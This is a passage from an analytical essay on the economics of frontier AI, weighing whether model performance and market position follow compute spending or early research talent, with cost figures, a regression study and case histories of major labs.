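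Public estimates for 2026 are mostly at or below the middle of that range. In *The price of the frontier*, the writer Dror Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts the costliest run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. That suggests about $400 million, compared with $720 million on the 2.4-fold trend. The chart probably misses some expensive models, since leading labs now disclose little about training. A scenario study, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), starts from about $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026. All these figures are well below Amodei's April 2024 prediction of $5 billion to $10 billion for 2025–2026, as reported in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

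The cost of one training run is only part of what a frontier lab has to spend. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development in the first half of 2026, nearly nine times the extrapolated cost of the largest run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that experiments and failed attempts bring a model's total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run. For Anthropic's spending to fit that assumption, its final runs would have had to cost at least $2.4 billion in those six months.

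Anthropic's commitments are larger still. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) put them at roughly $800 billion in October 2026, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. By 10 November they totaled $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

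Those contracts cover computers for serving customers as well as for research, so comparing the $900.9 billion with the cost of a training run would be misleading. The $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026 is almost three times Anthropic's rate of spending on compute in the first half of the year.

### From two graphics cards to thousands of chips

In 2012, compute was too cheap to concentrate the field, and skill was scarce. AlexNet's two graphics cards sold for about $500 each when new. Google paid $44 million for its three authors' company, 44,000 times the price of both cards. That price was for their future work, not for building one network, but even at a doctoral student's pay, a year of Alex Krizhevsky's time would have cost far more than the cards.

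By the time of GPT-3 in 2020, compute had become a larger expense than research staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent, research staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. When company shares were excluded from staff pay, the staff portion fell to between about a fifth and a third.

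The staff figures are rough. The researchers counted the people each lab credited and assumed that, for most models, a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on the model. Gemini Ultra had 941 contributors, many of whom probably did very little, so its staff share of 49 per cent may be too high.

These shares are evidence that a frontier lab needs more than chips. They do little to weaken the case that cost concentrates AI, because a poor lab would have struggled to pay for staff as well as hardware. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million and the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284, while the staff share hardly changed.

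### How many labs can survive?

A lab has to pay for training whether it has one customer or a billion. Serving one more customer costs relatively little. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economics paper on automation, gives a simple condition for when training is worthwhile:

(p − c) × U ≥ F

Here p is the price of a unit of use, c is the cost of providing it, U is the total use the lab expects over the model's life (counting later use for less) and F is the cost of training. Suppose a lab charges $10 for a million words and spends $4 producing them, which leaves $6 towards the cost of training. If training cost $1.2 billion, the lab has to sell 200 million of these million-word units to break even.

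Each lab in a market has to cover its fixed cost, F, from its own share of that market. If the labs are all the same size, the largest number that can survive is the market's total margin divided by F, as in these invented cases.

| Total margin in the market per year | Fixed cost of each lab per year | Most labs that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $10 billion | 6 |
| $60 billion | $20 billion | 3 |
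| $120 billion | $20 billion | 6 |
| $120 billion | $60 billion | 2 |

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Anthropic's accounts show how that might happen in AI. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. That left $13.9 billion towards its other costs, including $9.7 billion for research compute. If two identical labs had split those customers, each would have had just under $7 billion left, too little to pay for the same research.

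Two real labs would not have to behave like that. Each could spend less on research, or they could attract customers a single lab would have missed. But a lab that cuts its research risks falling behind, so it is hard for a small lab to stay at the frontier by spending less.

Competition on price could drive labs out even sooner. If customers think two models are equally good, each lab has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to the cost of serving customers, and then neither recovers its training costs. In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought the market was near that point. Anthropic has avoided it so far, since serving customers took only about 15 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

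### Could the market tip?

The economists Korinek and Vipra compare AI with online platforms such as social networks. In many platform markets, several firms accepted early losses because each hoped to outlast the others. Most eventually gave up, and the one or two survivors could charge monopoly prices, a process Korinek and Vipra call tipping.

AI has some of the same causes of concentration. One general-purpose model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a large lab can spread its training costs over many kinds of customer. Customers also tend to stay with a product they know. But ChatGPT users, unlike social network users, gain little when somebody else joins. User data can improve a model and so attract more users, although this helps the leader less if extra data soon stops being useful.

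The AI market could also tip toward one company for a reason that didn't apply to platforms. A lab with the best private model can use it to write code and do research, which helps the lab build the next model faster than its rivals. Its lead could keep growing if further progress does not become too difficult. Korinek and Vipra had little evidence for this in 2024. That year, Google reported that AI was producing more than a quarter of its new code.

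In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that AI might soon accelerate its progress enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the company's October filing as a claim that it will lose to competitors unless AI can improve AI. Its competitors are also trying to use AI to improve AI, so one lab would come to dominate the market only if it gained much more from this than the rest.

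### Owning the suppliers and the shops

Korinek and Vipra also warn of vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of supply. A company with its own chips, data centres, model and office software can refuse to sell computing power to a competing lab, or offer customers its own model first. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that a cloud company can reserve scarce chips for itself and use its existing profits to pay for a model.

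Integration can also lower prices. If a chipmaker, a cloud company and a lab are separate, each adds a profit margin, and customers pay all three. A single company might charge less overall and sell more. It also avoids the risk that a supplier will raise its price once the lab depends on it.

In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's only cloud provider, could "strangle" OpenAI in favour of Microsoft's own models. That did not happen, and OpenAI now has other suppliers. Cloud companies evidently want the income from renting out computing power, and several of them compete for it. They might be less willing to supply a rival if their own models began to lose badly.

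### Renting a place at the frontier

The high cost of compute limits the number of frontier labs, but it explains less about why a particular lab, such as Anthropic, is one of them. Microsoft and Amazon have money and chips but are not in the lead, and *Sovereign by necessity* notes that competing at the frontier also takes accumulated know-how "which money alone does not buy".

Anthropic could compete because it did not have to build its own data centres. In the first half of 2026, it spent $482 million on buildings and equipment, a twentieth of what it spent on research compute (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how quickly it found more capacity to meet unexpected demand for its coding tools.

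Investors made those deals possible. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, and Mowshowitz calculates that by October it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. The money seems to have served largely as a reserve that let Anthropic sign very large contracts. Anthropic could raise capital from Amazon and Google without giving them formal control because their shares in the company carry no votes.

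Renting compute can be expensive and risky. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts. Rijo reports that this was one of the main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million. The long contracts carry more risk. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the computers. Many of its own customers, however, can leave at short notice. Amodei has said that the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of the range it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

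A new lab could not sign contracts like these without revenue or very patient investors, and investors often back people they have heard of. David Silver, for example, raised $1.1 billion largely on the reputation he made at DeepMind. The early hiring may therefore have affected who could get compute as well as who could use it. This is a problem for the compute view, which assumes the money would have gone to the same few labs whoever worked there.

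### Cheaper followers

The cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising, but the cost of matching an old model falls quickly. DeepSeek's R1 model did about as well as OpenAI's o1 at reasoning for a reported training cost of under $6 million, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. Training GPT-4, a weaker model from 22 months earlier, would have cost very roughly $80 million, calculated in a similar way, as if the chips were rented. DeepSeek's figure covers only final training, not staff, failed experiments or the purchase of the chips, so a newcomer could not have set up a comparable lab for $6 million.

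*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that extra spending on training was yielding a shrinking advantage over downloadable models. If that continues, a company a few months behind can serve most customers without paying frontier prices, and control of the most advanced models will matter less. *Sovereign by necessity* counters that a country defending its computers needs to match the models an attacker has now, not the best models from several months ago.

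Cheap follower models could also leave fewer labs at the frontier, by shrinking the market for the best models while training costs rise. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* describes a scenario in which downloadable models take over routine work, and frontier labs have to recover their costs from the minority of customers who need the best models. Training compute grows 2.5-fold a year in this scenario while each calculation gets 25 per cent cheaper, so the cost of a training run rises by a factor of 1.875 a year, from $1.5 billion in 2026 to about $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce.

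### Is the market growing faster than the costs?

Korinek and Vipra could not tell in 2024 whether the cost of frontier models would grow faster than the market for them. So far, revenue has grown faster. They cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The cost of the largest known training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, and the market has clearly grown by more than that, even if Anthropic took some of its revenue from competitors.

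This helps explain why the market has not tipped. When Korinek and Vipra wrote their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had a model that beat the original GPT-4 on a public ranking based on users' votes. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so users would prefer its answer about 55 per cent of the time. Several labs are still close together at the end of 2026, although few of those 16 are among them.

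Growth may not keep pace with the cost of compute indefinitely. Labs are turning to the stock market for money, and even Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Some smaller labs have already given up competing at the frontier. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the start-up $650 million to license its technology. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of developing frontier models played an important part in that deal and in Google's deal with Character.AI.

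Elon Musk's xAI had enough money to take the opposite approach. It reached third place on the same ranking within 17 months of its founding but has since fallen behind the leaders.

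## Does model performance follow compute or people?

The largest statistical study of this question attributes most of the performance of the best models to compute. It probably overestimates compute's contribution to those models, and it cannot separate the effect of compute from the effect of the people who attract the money for it and know how to use it. By late 2026, AI was also doing some of those people's work, which could make compute matter more.

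### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, adjusted for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute as six operations for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, then fitted this equation:

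log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Ten times as much compute raises log₁₀(compute) by one, which adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)). A model that scored 50 per cent, where the log-odds are zero, would then score 1/(1 + e^(−0.79)), or about 69 per cent. One that scored 80 per cent would reach about 90 per cent.

The period term measures improvements that all developers shared, such as published methods. The developer term, the "secret sauce" of the title, measures how much better a company's models score than small developers' models with the same compute and release period. That advantage could come from better data, better engineering or training on a larger model's outputs. The remainder is specific to each model.

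Each of these terms can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. The period term was 0.69 higher at the end of the study than at the start, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 therefore needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score.

### Results by sample

Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and the developer explained 14 per cent. Nearly half the variation came from differences between individual models. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45 per cent.

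| Sample | Models | New score if a model at 50 per cent gets ten times the compute | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 69 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Major developers | 122 | 71 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Major developers' smaller models | 61 | 75 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Major developers' larger models | 61 | 61 per cent | 39 per cent |

Mertens and colleagues studied the frontier by comparing the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attributed 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance to compute and 88 per cent of the later one's. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 per cent and Llama 30.2 per cent, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which added 2.9 to the difference. Shared progress added 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3. GPT-4.5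 was less efficient relative to other OpenAI models than Llama was relative to other Meta models, which reduced the difference by 1.3.

Know-how mattered most for small models. Microsoft and Nvidia needed only about a sixtieth as much compute as small developers to reach the same score. The compute that major developers needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Developers' own methods contributed about as much to this fall as shared progress did. But some of this efficiency came from compute used to train other, larger models, which the compute formula leaves out. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, and Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model.

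OpenAI is estimated to have been about ten times as efficient as small developers and Anthropic about nine times, but both estimates are so uncertain that the labs may have had no advantage. Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. A company's general level of talent cannot explain differences among its own models, although the skill of particular teams might.

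### How reliable is the frontier figure?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size or how much data it was trained on. For GPT-4.5 and 15 other models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would help explain why the model looks so inefficient. Its loss of 1.3 in log-odds is equivalent to needing 44 times as much compute. If its true compute was a tenth of the estimate, compute contributed 2.1 to the gain rather than 2.9.

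The researchers also repeated the analysis without those 16 models, which made DeepSeek V3 the best late model. Compute was still the largest contributor, at +1.5, but the published figures for this check are inconsistent. The four contributions sum to 1.2, the stated total is 2.5, and the two models' scores imply a gain of 1.8.

The compute figure for DeepSeek V3 also appears to be about 18 times too high. It fits the formula only if all 671 billion of the model's weights count, but the model uses only about 37 billion per token. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute would contribute only about 0.5 of the gain of 1.8. The check therefore supports the main result much less than it seems to.

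The flatter slope for larger models also suggests a smaller role for compute, accounting for about two thirds of GPT-4.5's gain (1.7 of 2.5). That share could be too low, because errors in estimated compute make a slope look flatter than it is. Compute was probably still the biggest single cause of progress at the frontier up to early 2025, but 88 per cent is too precise a figure to rely on.

A different test gives a similar result. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the researchers estimated that compute accounted for 75 per cent of frontier performance in the first period and 73 per cent in the last.

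A bigger gap is that the study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers had no data on the compute these models use while reasoning. When they added ten reasoning models anyway, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the main factor.

Reasoning models have since become central to progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index of many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when these models appeared. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the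 difference. That method uses a lot of compute, but researchers first had to get it working.

### Compute depends on people

Even with perfect data, the regression could not measure how much researchers matter. Suppose two labs are equally good at training models, but one has famous founders, raises ten times as much money and buys ten times the compute. Its model scores 69 per cent, while the other lab's scores 50. The regression would attribute all 19 points to compute, although the founders' reputations brought in the money, as David Silver's did for his start-up. The early hires could therefore have mattered a great deal even if all developers used compute equally efficiently.

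A regression also explains only differences in performance. If every leading lab has excellent researchers, talent explains none of the gap between the labs, even though a lab without them might fail completely. The period term includes some of what researchers contributed, because published advances such as the Transformer helped everyone.

A lab does not always need talent to get compute. Google can pay for chips with advertising money, and Elon Musk could fund a new lab using his own fortune and contacts. Labs with similar amounts of compute can also differ in performance. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab used almost as much compute as Anthropic in December 2025, but its models were weaker.

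A better test would look at changes in compute that have nothing to do with a lab's staff. For instance, if two Chinese labs performed equally well and an export rule cut off only one lab's chip supplier, the gap that then opened between them would be a fairly clean measure of what compute contributes. Sudden departures from a lab that kept all its chips would be a similar test of what people contribute.

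### OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives data on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model gave to the correct next tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

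Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year until then and by about 17 per cent a year afterwards.

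Extra compute alone is unlikely to explain why the loss began falling seven times faster. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, so OpenAI would have needed roughly seven tenfold increases in the time one used to take. If its compute had been tripling every year, it would have had to start growing more than 2,000-fold a year. Either OpenAI found much better methods or something had been holding its pretraining back.

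The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), thinks performance followed both compute and people. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026 it released a model, code-named Spud, that combined two years of ordinary human research, and it then scaled up quickly with compute it already had. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, also points out that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

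If gw is right, this is good evidence that labs need know-how to make good use of compute. OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, yet its pretraining loss hardly changed. The comparison is loose, because much of that compute went to customers, experiments and reinforcement learning. But for two years, a very rich lab with some of the world's best researchers apparently could not turn more chips into much better pretraining.

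The size of the acceleration is uncertain. In later updates, METR estimated it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR also found a weaker speed-up at Anthropic and no matching break in two indexes of model capabilities. The test dataset was small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. The chart gives dates but no training compute, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from more chips and how much from better methods.

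Loss also leaves out what models learn later in training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but warned that the curve doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

### An AI that chooses experiments

Researchers are scarce partly because few people are good at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can do this, using eight open-ended research tasks such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. An AI or a human expert proposed each experiment and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU and ran one experiment at a time.

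The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much compute the expert and the AI needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the AI took 20, the AI's multiplier was 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its range included 1, so it may have been no better than the experts. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

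The models' final scores did not speed up in the same way, doubling relative to the experts' scores every 14.6 months throughout. AI was therefore reaching a good result much sooner, without a similar jump in the quality of its best result. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check. A lab deciding whether to spend $500 million on one training run does not get such quick feedback, because it cannot try 40 versions first.

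### Do researchers matter less now?

Suppose a lab's progress is its skill at choosing experiments multiplied by its compute. Lab A has a skill of 4 and one unit of compute, and lab B has a skill of 1 and three units, so lab A is ahead by 4 to 3. If both can then use an AI with a skill of 8 to choose experiments, lab B leads by 24 to 8, because lab A's better researchers no longer give it an advantage and lab B has more compute.

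Model performance could come to depend on compute rather than people if every lab can get equally good AI systems to do research, and those systems outperform people at the whole job. The TasteVal results make it more plausible that AI could outperform people on experiments with quick feedback. Equal access is doubtful, because the labs with the best models can use them privately before anyone else. In that case, scarce human researchers might matter less, but the lead they had helped to create would matter more.

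AI also seems to be worse at other parts of research. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. This is an imperfect test of quality, since an AI could propose a better experiment that nobody ran.

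Comparing an AI's judgement with that of experts also has limits, because experts disagree quite often. Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' choices within 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It estimates that human researchers agree with those choices 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model could therefore differ from the experts without being wrong.

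If AI speeds up only part of the work, the people who do the rest become more valuable. Suppose a project takes 40 days of choosing a problem and 60 days of experiments. Making the experiments 2.3 times as fast cuts the total from 100 days to 66, most of which is now spent choosing the problem. A lab would then have more reason to pay for someone who can choose well. Labs were still competing for researchers such as John Jumper in June 2026, which fits this account better than the idea that people no longer matter.

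It is also hard to tell how much AI has already accelerated research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that it had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger began in 2024, offers another explanation for the recent gains. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both speed-ups could have come from training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted on a large scale later than OpenAI. If so, the second happened because Anthropic adopted a known method, and not necessarily because AI was speeding up research.

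Todd also noted that the price of compute might be rising, as one would expect if methods were improving faster than the supply of chips was growing. Better methods can make each chip more useful, so labs will pay more for it. Automated research could have the same effect, which would favour labs that already have large supplies under contract. Some of those labs could pay for their contracts because investors trusted particular researchers. The early hires could therefore keep affecting who controls frontier AI even after AI can do the work that few other people could do when they were hired.

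## What happened to firms that hired early, and to those that did not?

Google, Facebook and Baidu built large deep learning labs between 2012 and 2015, but only Google makes one of the strongest models at the end of 2026. Facebook, now Meta, rebuilt its AI work almost from scratch in 2025 and is still catching up. Baidu trails Chinese start-ups that did not exist when it hired Andrew Ng. OpenAI and Anthropic, which came later, have better models than any of the three.

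### Choosing and scoring the cases

The early hirers in this comparison are firms that had built labs around well-known deep learning researchers by 2015. Twitter, Apple, Yahoo and Pinterest do not count because they bought only small teams. The second group consists of organisations that hired fewer of these researchers or none, and have since trained or financed some of the best models in the United States, Europe or China. Alibaba and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, would also belong in it, but there is less evidence about where their researchers came from.

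The rule for including firms in the table makes those that did not hire early look more successful than they were as a group, because they had to do well or spend a great deal to be included. The early hirers are included whatever happened to them later.

The scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. Its index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In October 2026 the company changed the tests so that 60 per cent of the index depends on private questions or answers, which makes it harder for a lab to tune a model to the tests. On 27 October no developer except Anthropic and OpenAI had a model that scored above 50. The top three have since released better models, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

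| Organisation | Early talent | Compute (H100s used in December 2025, where there is an estimate) | Best score, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Geoffrey Hinton's company; DeepMind | 1.58 million | 60 |
| Facebook, now Meta | Yann LeCun's lab | 1.00 million | 50 at most |
| Baidu | Kai Yu's and Andrew Ng's labs | Limited by US export controls | Not among the leaders |
| Microsoft | About 70 deep learning experts by 2014 | One of the four largest chip owners | Own models behind Google's and Meta's |
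| Amazon | A smaller machine learning lab | One of the four largest chip owners | Own models behind Google's and Meta's |
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever, from Google | 1.74 million | 62 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, from Baidu and Google | 1.19 million | 65 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Six founders from Google or DeepMind, hired at other times | 0.62 million | 50 at most |
| Mistral | Three founders from Facebook and DeepMind | Far less than the American labs | Not among the leaders |
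| Moonshot | A founder who had interned at Google | Limited by US export controls | 46 |
| DeepSeek | Almost none | Limited by US export controls | 32 |

### Google

Google was slow to turn its LaMDA chatbot into a product, so OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public first, in November 2022. Kahn reports employees' complaints about bureaucracy, but also the defence that a company with billions of users and large profits has more to lose from a bad product than a start-up does. Both explanations may be right, since Google's caution protected its search business but also gave OpenAI time to get ahead.

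ChatGPT scared Google into moving faster, but the effect may have worn off. In June 2026 Google's best models often ranked outside the top five, behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic and two Chinese labs. By November Google was third again with Gemini 4 Carbon. In another ranking that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. It described Google's Gemini 4 Neon as an "impressive improvement" but overrated.

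Google could fall behind for a few months and try again without endangering its lab, because it had advertising income, its own chips and products that already reached billions of people. Kahn thinks this reach will probably keep Google competitive as long as its technology roughly matches its rivals'. A start-up in the same position might have lost its investors. Google's recovery is therefore better evidence for the value of being rich than of hiring early.

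### Facebook

LeCun's lab did well for about a decade. It produced PyTorch and strong translation systems. In February 2023, a team of 14, many of them in Paris, published Llama, a language model that outsiders widely copied and adapted. But Business Insider reported in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 had left.

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a failure. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted using special unreleased versions of the model to get some of its published scores. LeCun says in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved.

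Zuckerberg then spent far more on new talent than DNNresearch had fetched at auction. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new Superintelligence Labs unit. Meta also offered some researchers at rival labs packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. By August, according to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*, it had restructured its AI work four times in six months and expected to bring in team leaders from Google, Apple and OpenAI. LeCun now reported to Wang, who was 28 and whom he considered inexperienced in research. In November *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) relayed the news that LeCun planned to leave.

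LeCun blames Meta's product teams, which he says ignored his lab's new ideas and stuck to safe, proven methods. He also thinks large language models will not lead to superintelligence, and says he had almost nothing to do with Meta's models after the first Llama. He had good reason to distance himself from Llama 4, which flopped, and he was starting his own company, but he had criticised language models in public for years before it came out. Facebook's most famous early hire was therefore not working on the kind of model people now use to judge AI labs.

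Meta had plenty of chips. It owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute and rented more from Google and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Its rebuilt team released Muse Spark in April 2026 and said the model matched a Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the training compute. Some of that saving would have come from methods that all developers shared, which Mertens and colleagues estimate cut the compute needed for a given score about threefold a year. That leaves at least another threefold saving for Meta's own changes. The comparison with Llama 4 relies on Meta's own claim, but it suggests that the old team had been using its chips badly.

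Muse Spark was still behind on many tests. On a set of doctoral-level science questions it scored 89.5 per cent, against 94.3 for Google's model and just under 93 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta trained a larger successor at its new gigawatt data centre and announced it as a frontier model in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Meta found that it did better on unfamiliar tasks than the earlier model's results predicted, and attributed this to the larger base model. On Artificial Analysis' index, one version had the top score on one of the nine tests but scored no more than 50 overall.

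### Baidu

Baidu had an early chance to bet on larger networks and datasets. In December 2017 its Silicon Valley researchers published measurements of how error in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech fell as networks and datasets grew. OpenAI's better-known paper on language models came out more than two years later. Ng had already left Baidu in March 2017, and Amodei had left before him.

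Baidu put much of its effort into search, speech and self-driving cars, and did not build anything like GPT-3 from those results. In March 2023 it became one of the first big Chinese companies to show a rival to ChatGPT, Ernie Bot. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued for keeping the best models closed, but changed course in 2025 after DeepSeek's free models had won over many developers.

American export controls can help to explain why Baidu is behind OpenAI, but not why it is behind Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are subject to the same rules. The main restrictions on AI chips also began in October 2022, nearly five years after Baidu published its scaling results. Staff departures and a different commercial strategy are more likely causes, though there is little public evidence about how Baidu's managers made these choices.

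### Microsoft and Amazon buy in

Microsoft turned to OpenAI because its own AI work was behind. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google's lead. Microsoft's researchers had needed about six months to train a copy of Google's BERT because the company's computers were not set up for models of that size. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI a month after Scott's email, which became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

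Microsoft already had dozens of deep learning experts and a huge cloud business, but it lacked the practical skill of training very large models. Its own models still trail, even though it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, through its 2024 deal with Inflection AI.

Amazon made a similar deal four years after Microsoft. In September 2023 it agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to use Amazon's cloud and the chips Amazon designs. This gave Amazon a strong model to offer its cloud customers and a demanding user for its chips, without having to train a leading model itself.

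Investing gave both companies a share of the profits but left them dependent on suppliers they do not control. Kahn reports that by June 2026, Microsoft was alarmed at OpenAI's and Anthropic's power over prices. It had released cheaper models of its own and was considering offering DeepSeek's to its customers. Kahn thinks Microsoft was trying to avoid losing rather than to win, which is a reasonable aim for a company that can sell software no matter who has the best model.

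### xAI had chips and Mistral had know-how

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, too late for the early hiring. He recruited experienced people, half of them from Google or DeepMind. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused Memphis factory in about four months. Its second site in the city, Colossus 2, is now the largest AI data centre in the world.

In August 2026 Grok 4.6, from xAI's successor, came within two points of the lead. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave it 61 points, 23 more than Grok 4.3, and gave Anthropic's leading model 63. By late October no SpaceX model was within eight points of the leader. Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models, but part of the wider gap comes from a new version of the index, which uses different tests. The best downloadable model was three points behind the leader on the old tests and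 12 behind on the new ones.

Two of Mistral's three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had worked on the first Llama in Facebook's Paris lab. The third, Arthur Mensch, had co-written DeepMind's 2022 paper on training smaller models on more text. They founded Mistral in April 2023, two months after Llama came out, and raised €105 million that June, before they had a product. In September they released a small model that beat a Llama model almost twice its size.

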